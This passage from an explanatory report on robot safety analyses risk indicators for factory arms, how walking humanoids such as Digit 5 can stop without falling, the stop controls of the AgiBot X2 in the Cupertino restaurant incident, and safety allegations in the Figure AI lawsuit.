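Turning the head triples the score in the first scene, as the designers intended. But H is slightly lower in the third scene, where the arm is about to hit a worker at full speed, than in the fourth, where it is slowly moving away from an inattentive worker at the edge of its reach. No single threshold on H would therefore stop the arm in the third scene and let it continue in the fourth. This weakness comes from averaging, which lets a low value on one indicator offset a high value on another. Katranis and colleagues advise people to examine all the indicators before deciding whether to act, and they set no score at which a robot should slow or stop.

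The double weight for attention is also open to question. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) calculated the probability that a farm robot's ultraviolet lamp would injure someone who knew about the robot and deliberately approached it. A better detection system cut the risk by a factor of ten, but the person's awareness did not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A factory arm poses different dangers, but a worker watching it may still misjudge where it will move next.

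The distance indicator cannot replace the protective distance that factory engineers calculate. Katranis and colleagues require d_min to be at least the arm's speed multiplied by its stopping time. For an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and stops in 0.3 seconds, d_min must be at least 0.30 metres. The protective distance calculated earlier for the same arm was larger, at 1.15 metres, mostly because it also allows for the person walking towards the arm.

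### Tests on recordings and in simulation

Katranis and colleagues reported on two recorded handovers in which a UR10 arm passed an object to a person. The arm moved the same way both times, and its velocity indicator peaked at about 0.55. In the safe recording, the person watched the arm and began outside its reach, and the head indicator stayed near 0. In the dangerous one, the person looked away and stood close for much longer, and the head indicator stayed near 1.

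This shows that the formulas respond to a difference the team staged, but not that a high score predicts an injury. Two recordings are also too few to estimate how often false alarms or missed failures occur. The distance indicator reached its maximum even in the safe handover, because a person has to come close to take an object. A robot that stopped whenever that indicator was high would never complete a handover.

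The team's next dataset, *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025), included actual contact. It recorded a Franka arm handing over boxes, holding them while a person polished them, and moving while a person stood nearby. Each activity had a safe version and one with a staged collision. A laser scanner captured 4,431 three-dimensional images at about ten per second, while trackers followed the person's head, hands and shoulders.

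Plahl and colleagues also estimated the force of each contact. They calculated the torque each joint should need for its movement, subtracted this from the measured torque, and converted the difference into a force at the tool. The handover collision produced a clear peak. The other two stood out less because the arm yielded on contact and made a safety stop before the force grew large. The estimates were off by a few newtons because the model left out the weight of the gripper, so a heavy load could hide a contact or look like one.

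Faults in the robot itself are too rare and dangerous to collect this way, so Ma, Patel and colleagues simulated them, with BAuA funding, in *A Time-series Data Generation Tool for Risk Assessment of Robotic Applications* (2025). They ran 100 welding and 100 drilling trials, corrupting the position reading of one joint in each. Half the faults were biases, which shift the reading, and half were random noise. A monitor recorded a safety violation whenever the tool came within 20 centimetres of a simulated hand.

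Biased readings led to 1,402 recorded moments of violation in welding and 1,092 in drilling, while noise led to none. A bias often made the arm accelerate unexpectedly, whereas noise usually prevented the planner from finding a path, so the arm waited or skipped a step. Because the same sensor can fail harmlessly or dangerously, a monitor that treated every fault as a danger would raise many false alarms. But the simulated hands stayed still, so the trials did not include a worker reaching in or pulling back.

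### Where the probabilities come from

In the sharp-part example, the slower movement stayed within the risk limit because the program estimated the probability of contact at 0.005. If the true probability were above 0.01, the risk would exceed the limit. Engineers would have to watch thousands of similar passes to confirm such a small probability, and a new worker or a rearranged bench could make the result outdated.

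Voos and Ertle accepted this objection, judging that exact probabilities would take an enormous number of experiments. They pointed out that people don't calculate the chance that a stove is hot before deciding not to touch it. Their program used fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "small" and "large". One rule rates the physical risk as large if the distance is small and the camera system is highly confident that the object is a person. Engineers can write and check such rules easily, but they still have to choose where "small" begins, and that choice determines when the robot slows. The rule also depends on the confidence being right, so it does not apply if the camera system mistakes a person for a coat stand.

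Katranis and colleagues scored measurable conditions instead of estimating probabilities. This makes the method transparent and avoids the need for large sets of labelled data. But a score of 0.5 does not correspond to any particular probability of harm, so a factory cannot compare it with the accident rate it considers acceptable.

Another approach keeps the probabilities and estimates them from the circumstances. In *SINADRA*, Reich and Trapp proposed a risk monitor for self-driving vehicles that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. The monitor can then account for conditions that make a change in behaviour likely before the change happens. Reich and Wellstein, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, turned the idea into open-source software that classifies the situation, predicts what others intend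 to do, generates their possible paths and calculates the risk. They demonstrated it in a driving simulator by estimating the risk that the vehicle in front would brake. Using it in a factory would require the corresponding probabilities for workers, such as how often a person reaches towards a part that has just fallen.

Katranis and colleagues left measurement errors, which add to the uncertainty, to future work. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) addresses these errors for cameras. Its system estimates the position of each body part and the likely error, predicts how the person will move, and passes a set of possible positions to a safety controller. It also checks for images unlike those in its training data. This makes the estimate of the person's possible positions more trustworthy, but the probability that they will be hurt has to be calculated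 separately.

### Grading injuries

Severity grades are usually ordinal, which means they rank injuries without measuring how far apart they are. Grade 7 is worse than grade 5, but not necessarily 1.4 times as bad. When probability is multiplied by such a grade, the choice of numbers can change which risk ranks higher. For example, a bruise with probability 0.02 and grade 3 scores 0.06, and a deep cut with probability 0.005 and grade 7 scores 0.035. If the designers grade the cut 15 instead, the injuries keep their order of severity, but the cut scores 0.075 and becomes the greater risk.

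Ertle and colleagues rated risk on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible accident. The values in between depend on the function the designer chooses. For plastic near a stove, they chose a straight line, which gives a risk of 0.5 at 25 centimetres, but they note that designers could use a curve instead.

Plahl and colleagues' force estimates come closer to solving the problem, because 100 newtons is twice 50. But force does not translate directly into injury, since the same push can be harmless to a forearm and dangerous to an eye. The researchers suggest estimating the likelihood of injury from the force as a next step. Their method also measures force only after contact begins, so a robot would need to predict the force in order to slow down beforehand.

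*Fraunhofer IFF demonstrates adaptive safety logic for industrial robots*, in All About Industries, describes a system from the Magdeburg research institute (Fraunhofer IFF, 2026) that slows a robot arm before contact to a limit set for the nearest part of the body, as Bricher and Müller's arm did. It also checks whether the arm could trap the person against something fixed. The system thus uses pain limits for each part of the body instead of a general severity grade, but the institute's announcement gives no test figures.

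### Hazards that nobody listed

A risk program counts only the hazards its designers included. The Stuttgart method has no input for what the arm is holding, so the score in the opening example would be the same whether the part was sharp or soft. An arm that pressed a blade against someone's hand at 200 millimetres per second would score zero, because that speed is below V_min. Katranis and colleagues propose adding joint forces and torques to deal with collisions, which would help with the pressure but not the sharpness.

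Ertle and colleagues tried to cover unlisted cases by writing rules about properties instead of particular objects. A rule about plastic and heat applies to a bowl the robot has never encountered, if the robot can tell that the bowl is plastic. They preferred to start with rules that are too cautious and let engineers add exceptions later. But exceptions can also hide hazards. Their hot-liquid rule makes an exception for handing someone a cup of coffee, which it treats as safe because that is the robot's job. The rule refers only to a "human", so handing the same cup to a toddler would also count as safe.

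They acknowledged that the engineers' list would be incomplete and suggested that a human supervisor could teach the robot by entering risk ratings during simulations and trial runs. Ertle's thesis explored learning from demonstrations in ironing and stacking tasks. But a supervisor can correct only the situations that come up, and the most serious hazards may never appear in training.

Engineers can limit the problem by letting the risk program slow the arm further but never relax its fixed limits. The worker is then at least as well protected from an unlisted hazard as without the program, because the scanner still triggers a protective stop at the usual distance. However, the robot still stops for people who are in no danger.

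## Digit, a walking robot that falls when its power is cut

Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics in Oregon, moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. Because it walks on two legs, it falls over when it loses power, whereas a factory arm's brakes hold the arm in place. Over several generations of the robot, Digit's designers have been working out how to stop it without letting it fall on someone.

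### Why a balancing robot needs power to stop

A person standing still constantly sways a little and corrects for it with small movements of the ankles and hips. A two-legged robot does the same with motors. If its power is cut and the joints turn freely, the legs buckle. Locking the joints may not prevent a fall, because a walking robot is often leaning or has one foot in the air. A report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), concludes that engineers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

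The newest model, Digit 5, is nearly six feet (about 1.8 metres) tall and weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026). Its weight is about twice the average that Prather and Keller give for current humanoids. A rigid post 1.8 metres tall, starting at rest and leaning 5 degrees, takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second. A robot with bending knees falls differently, but someone beside it would have a similarly short time to notice and step away.

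A robot that is already walking also has to deal with its own momentum. In a simplified model that keeps the centre of mass at a constant height, the robot comes to rest only if it puts a foot at the capture point, a distance d ahead of the centre of mass:

d = v√(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed, h the height of the centre of mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. At a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 0.9 metres, d is 30 centimetres. If neither foot is that far forward yet, the robot must take another step before it can stop, and it needs its motors for that.

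Ding and colleagues call this problem the fail-passive gap. An ordinary machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill, which it can hold only while its balance-control software keeps working. They found no certified way to stop such a robot.

### From a remote button to an onboard controller

Agility Robotics began as a small research team that tested its robots far from the public and gave safety a low priority. Agility's *Built for the Real World* explains how this changed once the company had customers, including Amazon in 2023. Up to the third generation, Digit's only safety system was a remote emergency stop.

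The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, which created a new danger because Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. Agility does not explain the falls further, but factory safety links normally stop the equipment when the signal is lost, because a lost signal could mean either a broken connection or an emergency. An unnecessary stop reduces production slightly if the robot is an arm, but it can make a walking robot fall.

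The next design had an onboard safety controller, a small industrial computer that steps in if the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also gave Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors on until the robot can stop without falling and then cuts the power, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot now makes the same controlled stop when it loses communication. The customer's staff can also intervene using a control pendant.

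Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the safety functions of Digit's onboard controller meet performance level d, the level Universal Robots reports for its arms. That rating is less informative for a walking robot. The power cut that follows braking ends an arm's movement even if the arm brakes badly, but it prevents Digit from recovering if the robot loses its balance while stopping. Digit also has to finish in a pose it can hold without power.

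Whether Digit reaches a safe state depends on the floor, the load and the position of its feet, as well as on the electronics. Prather and Keller argue that performance levels suit simple functions better than balance, and they found no test methods for validating balance as a safety function.

Agility judged that the onboard controller and the category 1 stop were still not enough to protect people nearby. All the robots it has deployed work behind physical barriers.

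### How Digit 5 responds to people

Agility announced Digit 5 in September 2026 as a robot that can work without barriers. The company calls this cooperative safety, meaning that the robot shares a space with people but keeps a safe distance from them. In an interview with Tech Briefs, Agility's Melonee Wise distinguished this from collaborative safety, where a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time.

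Digit 5 looks for people using several kinds of sensor and learned models. It responds to them by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company's press release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026). It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

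Each response has a drawback. Walking out of the way lets work continue, but the robot is still moving and could trip. Standing still resembles a category 2 stop, in which the motors stay on to hold the robot's position, so a power failure or a hard push could still bring it down. Sitting removes most of the danger of a fall, but it may block an aisle, and it takes enough time that a robot that sat down for every passer-by would get little work done.

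*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops down as a person comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can do this, but not how reliably or quickly it detects people in a busy warehouse.

The models that detect people run on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA processor. It is part of Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware, safety software and inspection services that NVIDIA adapted from its work on self-driving vehicles. A section of the processor called the safety island has its own power, clock and connections, so it can keep working if the main part fails. NVIDIA describes the island as capable of safety integrity level (SIL) 3, on a scale from the general standard for safety electronics. Factory robots usually need to meet either SIL 2, which is less demanding, or performance level d.

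Koetsier reports that Digit 5 also has an independent safety controller. NVIDIA's description doesn't make clear whether this is the safety island or a separate computer like the one on the previous model. Either arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple controller can overrule a complex one. But if the learned model misses a person, the safety controller may not stop the robot.

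Onboard cameras also cannot see a worker behind a stack of pallets. Agility has partnered with the safety company FORT Robotics to get signals from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors.

NVIDIA's published example of such a system uses an autonomous forklift. Cameras around a loading area track the workers and the forklift. The forklift's own sensors can mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so the system switches off the forklift's onboard safety functions while it is inside a trailer and nobody is in the area. The system switches them back on when a worker enters, or when a monitor detects a blocked camera, a lost connection or images unlike those in the training data, for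 example because the lights have dimmed.

Engineers who adapt this idea to Digit will have to decide whether the outside cameras can only stop the robot or can also relax its onboard safeguards. If the cameras can only stop it, the onboard safeguards still protect anyone the cameras miss. The forklift system lets the cameras relax the safeguards too, which keeps the machine working but can leave a person the cameras miss without either protection.

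### Stopping before a fall becomes unavoidable

Someone may press the emergency stop button at any moment, including when the robot is mid-stride with a heavy box. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats the button as a switch to a fallback controller, which keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a stable final pose. The robot must get there without falling, making a forbidden collision or pushing a joint past its limit. The states from which the controller can reliably do so form the safe-stoppable envelope.

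A simple way to write the condition for a state s is:

P(stable pose without failure | s) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is for the case where the fallback controller takes over in state s, and δ is the failure probability the designers accept. If δ is 0.01, up to one in a hundred stops from that state may end in a fall or another failure.

The robot has to stay inside the envelope all the time, because someone could press the emergency stop at any moment. This restricts what it can do even during normal work. It should not take a long, fast stride if the fallback controller could not recover partway through, even if the walking software could manage the stride.

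The paper proposes training a neural network to estimate from data whether the robot is inside the envelope. If the network underestimates the envelope, the robot works more slowly than it needs to. If it overestimates the envelope, the error may go unnoticed until someone presses the button and the robot falls. The envelope also depends on the fallback controller, and an unfamiliar load or a slippery floor could shrink it without the network detecting the change.

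A robot can sometimes avoid a fall by leaning on something. In *First do not fall*, Anne, Dalin and colleagues (2022) developed a method for a damaged humanoid near a wall. A neural network chooses where the robot should place its hand, based on its posture and the distance and angle of the wall. A controller then moves the body into a stable position. In simulation, a 1.75-metre, 100-kilogram TALOS robot avoided more than 75 per cent of avoidable falls. The method also worked on the real robot, but it needs a wall within reach and nobody standing between the robot and the wall.

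### Falling with less force

Other researchers have studied how a humanoid should land when it cannot avoid falling. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared controlled falls with a passive collapse in which the motors exert no torque, much as after a power cut. The passive collapse produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several impact peaks above 400 newtons.

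*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines a network that predicts falls with a controller that takes over for the landing. The team simulated 81,920 walks by a Unitree G1 humanoid and disturbed each one in up to three ways. The disturbances included pushes, slipping feet, obstacles up to 15 centimetres high, and delays of up to 200 milliseconds between sensing and movement.

To train the predictor, they labelled the first two-thirds of each recording as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling. They left out the part in between, when it was unclear whether the robot could still recover. The predictor ran in less than half a millisecond and had a false alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

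The landing controller learned by trial and error in simulation, with penalties for hard impacts and overloaded joints. Compared with unprotected falls, SafeFall reduced peak contact forces on the G1 by 68.3 per cent and peak joint torques by 78.4 per cent. It also prevented 99.3 per cent of collisions involving vulnerable parts.

These figures concern damage to the robot. Meng and colleagues gave impacts on the head and hands, which contain costly and delicate parts, 1,000 times the weight of impacts on the shins and shoulders. Impacts on the torso and thighs had half the weight of those on the shins, which encouraged the robot to land on its torso and thighs. There was no penalty for hitting bystanders, so a controlled roll might bring the torso down on someone a limp collapse would have missed.

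The predictor would not give people much warning either. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 centimetres in 100 milliseconds. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to Digit 5, since Meng and colleagues give 30 to 80 kilograms as the weight range of full-scale humanoids.

To protect bystanders, Prather and Keller suggest testing whether a robot can direct its fall away from anyone nearby. They also mention soft contact points, a low centre of gravity and airbags. Falling away from people works only if there is a clear space to fall into, and there may be none in a narrow aisle with workers at both ends.

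### The space a falling robot needs

The protective distance for a factory arm covers how far the arm travels before it stops, but a walking robot can stop completely and then topple onto someone more than a metre away. Prather and Keller illustrate the danger with a fall zone, which they offer as an example rather than a proposed rule. The zone is a circle around the robot with a radius equal to the robot's height. It changes shape with the robot's speed and direction, because a moving robot falls further forwards.

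The table adds a fall zone to the protective distance calculated earlier for an illustrative arm. The walking robot is 1.8 metres tall and moves at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and 1 second to stop and sit down, an assumed time for this example. Anyone approaching has to stay outside the fall zone until the robot is seated.

| Part of the distance | Arm | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
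| Person's walk until the robot is still or seated | 0.64 m | 1.76 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Intrusion distance | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Position uncertainty | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
| Fall zone | none | 1.80 m |
| Protective distance | 1.15 m | 4.42 m |

The fall zone accounts for more than half of the 3.27-metre increase, and most of the rest comes from the slower stop. The zone may need to be even larger when Digit 5 reaches for a shelf, since its hands can be 2.2 metres above the floor. Digit 5 can also carry 23 kilograms, and a load may fly out of its grip as the robot falls.

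A person who steps round a corner 2 metres from this robot is already well inside the protective distance. By sitting down before the person gets closer, the robot can then reduce the danger but not remove it. Dropping quickly, as in Agility's video, therefore makes sense, provided the movement does not unbalance the robot or hit someone. Prather and Keller warn that the movements a humanoid makes to keep its balance during a stop, such as recoiling, can create new hazards.

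Engineers cannot rely on force limits instead. ISO/TS 15066 sets contact limits for arms on stable bases, and Prather and Keller say the right limits for a humanoid are unknown.

The fall zone also affects the business case. In the Bloomberg article reprinted by Claims Journal, Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said customers cannot put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls". If those figures are in feet, each enclosure covers about 19 square metres, while a circle with a radius of 4.42 metres covers about 61. Removing the walls saves space only because people can use the same floor when the robot is elsewhere, so the benefit depends on how often people and robots meet.

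### What 65,000 hours of operation can show

Agility says its robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal, which gives no count of falls or injuries. Even if nobody was harmed in that time, the hours would support only a modest safety claim.

Suppose harmful events happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The highest rate still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05, which is about 3/T. This result is known as the rule of three. For 65,000 hours, the upper bound is 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ harmful events per hour, or one in about 21,700 hours.

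The true rate could be far lower, but the record could not prove that. At a rate equal to the bound, 150 robots working 20 hours a day would cause a harmful event about once a week. To lower the bound to 10⁻⁶ per hour, Agility would need 3 million hours without a harmful event, about 46 times its current total. The same 150 robots would need 1,000 days to accumulate those hours. A single harmful event in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

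The calculation also assumes that future conditions match past ones, but earlier models worked behind barriers, where a fall was unlikely to hurt anyone, and Digit 5 has new legs and sensors. Their operating hours can show how well the robots carry bins and perhaps how often they fall, but not whether Digit 5 detects people and responds in time. Pearl reports that an earlier Digit apparently passed a safety test that Agility called "OSHA-recognized", but that result has the same limitation. Koetsier expects the first customers to receive Digit 5 in mid-2027, with a wider release late that year.

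For a system that detects people, the number of encounters is more informative than the number of hours. The rule of three also applies to encounters, so if Digit 5 responded correctly in 3,000 independent encounters, its failure rate would probably be below one in 1,000. If each robot met 20 people an hour, it could still fail about once every 50 hours. The encounters would also have to include difficult cases, such as people kneeling, carrying large boxes or standing in poor light.

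Performance level d allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, but that limit covers failures of the control system, not errors by a perception model that is running as designed. If the model mistakes a kneeling worker for a box, the robot will keep walking even if every sensor and circuit is working perfectly.

Carmakers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Prather and Keller argue that humanoids need a similar approach. They would judge balance and other complex behaviour by how often it succeeds under stated conditions, as well as by how often the equipment fails.

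### Rules still being written

Most robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or is stable by itself. Prather and Keller found only one standard that does not exclude legged robots, the US standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. But its stability rules cover only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base.

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee members on a draft, a stage that comes before the wider vote on a draft international standard. The standard will cover legged robots and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not apply to humanoids in homes or shops. It will also leave out robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part will deal with fitting the robots into a workplace.

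Agility and NVIDIA are helping to write ISO 25785-1. They bring experience that few others have, but they also have a commercial interest in requirements that their products can meet.

Another document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, covers the use of AI in safety functions. NVIDIA described it as forthcoming when launching Halos for Robotics. Agility is contributing to the document and wants it to reflect the principles that manufacturers should measure how well a model performs, including how well the system detects the model's failures, and should keep monitoring the model after delivery for poor performance and unexpected conditions. These principles address the gap that performance levels leave, but a factory would still need to know what rate of missed people is acceptable.

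For now, Agility is having NVIDIA's inspection laboratory check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against existing standards. An outside certification body then makes the final decision. The laboratory is an accredited inspection body, but NVIDIA also supplies the robot's processor, so the outside body's review is stronger independent evidence. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid had yet been certified to work outside a protected area.

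In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the older Machinery Directive in January 2027. Unlike ISO standards, which companies follow voluntarily, the regulation is law. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether this includes a model that stops learning before delivery is open to interpretation. Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, so the interpretation could determine who has to approve Digit 5's detection of people.

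## Stop controls in restaurants and homes

Digit works behind barriers, and its customers' staff can stop it with a pendant. Humanoids in restaurants and homes may have neither safeguard, and the nearest person may be a waiter, a guest or a child who has never learned how to stop a robot. Two disputed cases, one in a restaurant and one at a robot maker, raise the question of whether the people nearby had a reliable stop control.

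### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026, a small humanoid was performing at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, where diners cook their food in pots of hot broth. It knocked plates and chopsticks off a table, and a customer's video spread widely in March. Ngo (2026) reports in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* that one employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to duck its swinging hands. An employee said the only damage was a few spilled sauces.

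Staff said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* quotes an employee saying someone "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control", according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*. The company said that the robot's movements were preprogrammed, that a guest had asked for it to come closer to the table than usual, and that the limited space had affected its movement.

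Both accounts can be true. Staff emphasised the choice of dance and the company emphasised the location, but neither described a fault in the robot. It apparently carried out a programmed routine in a place too small for it. A runtime monitor that checked only for faulty joints or sensors would not have raised an alarm.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which tracks AI incidents, took a different view. Its *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026) treats the staff's need to restrain the robot as a sign of malfunction or loss of control. An AI system wrote that text, so it is weak evidence against the two accounts. It is right about the danger, though, because the robot could have burned or struck someone even if it was working as programmed.

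### How to stop an AgiBot X2

The robot appears to be an X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, according to The American Bazaar, which cites TechCrunch. The X2 is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. People operate it with a PlayStation 5 game controller, a phone app or spoken commands. AgiBot's 2025 user manual describes several ways to stop it or switch it off.

| Control | What the operator does | What happens |
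|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop on the controller | Presses L1, R1 and Create together | The joints go limp and the robot collapses |
| Damping mode on the controller | Presses L2, R2 and Create together | The joints resist movement and the robot sinks slowly |
| Emergency stop or damping mode in the app | Taps a button, then confirms | The same as on the controller |
| Power button on the battery, at the robot's back | Presses briefly, then holds for about 5 seconds | The robot switches off |

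The manual describes pressing the power button as the last step of an ordinary shutdown, after someone has laid the robot down, seated it or hung it from a hoist. Its text mentions no emergency stop button on the robot's body. To stop the robot with the power button during a dance, someone would have to hold the button for five seconds while within reach of its arms.

These controls fit poorly with ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, which requires that a single human action trigger the stop. Pressing three buttons together might count as one action, but only if the person remembers which three to press. The app requires two actions. The standard also requires the stop to be available at all times, but AgiBot warns that a low controller battery may prevent the operator from changing modes, and the emergency stop is one of those modes.

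Users of the X2 also have to think before pressing its emergency stop, which resembles a category 0 stop and makes the robot fall, as Digit did when it lost power. AgiBot tells users to keep the robot in a protective frame and to use the emergency stop only in an emergency. A waiter next to a table of hot broth would have to consider where the 35-kilogram robot might land.

This may explain why the app asks users to confirm a stop, since an accidental tap would drop the robot. The app also asks for confirmation before it plays a downloaded performance, which is a better place for a delay. If the robot could end its dance standing and balanced, the designers could require confirmation only to start a performance.

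Some evidence suggests that the staff used a command other than the emergency stop. The robot froze in mid-move when they eventually deactivated it, according to KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, but an X2 in emergency stop mode would have gone limp. The X2's standing mode locks the joints in position, which would look like freezing, but the robot does not balance itself in that mode and might need someone to hold it up. The robot may also have been a different model or had different software.

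It is unclear who had the controller, whether the staff knew the button combination, and how long they took to end the dance. The video therefore does not show whether the stop control failed, was out of reach or was unfamiliar to the people who needed it.

### Keeping the dance away from the table

AgiBot's main protection against collisions is an instruction to keep people and objects at least 1 metre away during a performance. The manual also warns against using the robot in cramped or crowded places and forbids intervening by hand while it is moving. If the robot was an X2, the restaurant broke the distance rule by bringing it to the table, and the employees broke the rule against intervening by holding it back.

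Even AgiBot's 1-metre rule leaves little margin for a fall. Prather and Keller's illustrative fall zone has a radius equal to the robot's height, which is 1.31 metres for the X2. An X2 that fell at full length could hit someone outside the clear area, although one whose legs buckled would probably land closer.

The manual describes no protective stop for when a person or table is too close. The standard X2 has a colour camera, while the more expensive X2 Ultra adds a laser scanner and a depth camera. With such sensors, the robot could check for free space before a vigorous dance and not start if a table was in the way. It would have to keep checking during the dance, because a guest could step forward.

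Other robots have more obvious stop controls. Rainbow Robotics puts an emergency stop button on the rear of a legged robot. Pressing it makes the joints resist movement, so the robot may settle to the ground under its own weight. AgiBot's wheeled robot, the G2, also has an emergency stop button, which AgiBot tells users to check before each use. A wheeled robot with a stable base is easier to stop this way because it stays upright without power.

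### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A dispute over a stop control also features in a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian developer of general-purpose humanoids. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. He also says the company had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to reach the market quickly. Figure told CNBC that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

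The allegations about the robots concern three matters:

- **Impact forces.** Tests of the F.02 model allegedly produced more than 20 times the force at which people feel pain, according to Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports the claim that the forces were more than double those needed to break an adult skull.
- **The refrigerator.** A malfunctioning robot allegedly struck a stainless-steel refrigerator door and narrowly missed an employee. Futurism quotes the suit as describing a gash a quarter of an inch deep, or about 6 millimetres. Robotics and Automation News gives three-quarters of an inch but credits Futurism, so the larger figure is probably a copying error.
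- **The emergency stop.** Figure allegedly dropped a certification for the emergency stop, and employees allegedly stood near the robots without barriers, training or reliable stop controls, according to Kalil. The law firm DDG writes that Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop system.

These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and most of the press reports appeared within days of the filing, before a court could weigh the evidence. The force figures are also hard to interpret without details of the tests. The pain threshold differs between parts of the body, so "20 times the pain threshold" could mean very different forces. The speed of the movement and the shape of the part that struck the sensor also matter.

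A robot without the certification may still have a working emergency stop, but outsiders have less evidence that it will work when someone needs it. If Figure did drop the certification, as alleged, the significance depends on why it did so and whether it tested the stop in some other way. Kalil separately reports that Figure allegedly removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

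A better stop button would probably not have prevented the alleged blow to the refrigerator, because a hand moving at 2 metres per second crosses half a metre in a quarter of a second, about the time a person needs just to react. Pressing it could prevent a second blow, but only limits on force and speed, or an automatic stop, could make the first one less dangerous.

### Finding the button in time

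The chance that someone stops a robot in an emergency is the product of four probabilities: that they notice the danger, know which control to use, reach it in time and find that it works. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

P(stop) = P(notice) × P(know) × P(reach) × P(work)

In an invented example, a visitor to a home notices the danger with probability 0.95, knows the control with probability 0.4 and reaches it in time with probability 0.8. If the control works 99.9 per cent of the time, the visitor stops the robot in about 30 per cent of emergencies. A control that always worked would barely change that result, but raising the chance that the visitor knows the control to 0.9 would increase successful stops to about 68 per cent.

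Manufacturers could measure the missing probabilities by asking people who have never seen the robot to stop it during a harmless movement. The test should record how many succeed, how many give up and how long they take. It should also include people who are holding a child or a hot pan, since people may not have both hands free in an emergency.

An app alone is a poor emergency control for a home. Only people who have installed it and connected it to the robot can use it, and the owner may be out with the only connected phone. Even the owner has to find the phone, unlock it and open the app. TechSpot reports that viewers of the Haidilao video raised this concern and asked why the robot had no large red button on its back. In *The robot didn’t go rogue*, Boran also treats the lack of a reliable hard stop as part of the problem.

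A button on the body has drawbacks too. A person must get behind a moving robot to press a button on its back. A child might press it for fun, and if the robot then went limp it could fall on the child, so a home robot may need a stop that lowers it gently. A separate wall button or pendant lets a person stay clear of the moving arms, but a pendant can end up in a drawer with a flat battery. A home may therefore need both a button on the robot and one away from it, though neither helps someone who cannot move their arms.

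More people should also be allowed to stop the robot than to give it other commands. Letting a visitor stop it usually does little harm, provided the stop itself is safe, but letting a child make it dance vigorously may hurt someone. AgiBot's voice control does nearly the opposite. With the external microphone supplied for the software version in the manual, the robot needs no wake word, so anyone who speaks into the microphone can tell it to walk or give a hug. The manual's list of voice commands does not include an emergency stop.

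### What the household standards cover

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), is the main international standard for robots in homes. It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. It contains requirements and guidelines for safe design, protective measures and the information that manufacturers give users.

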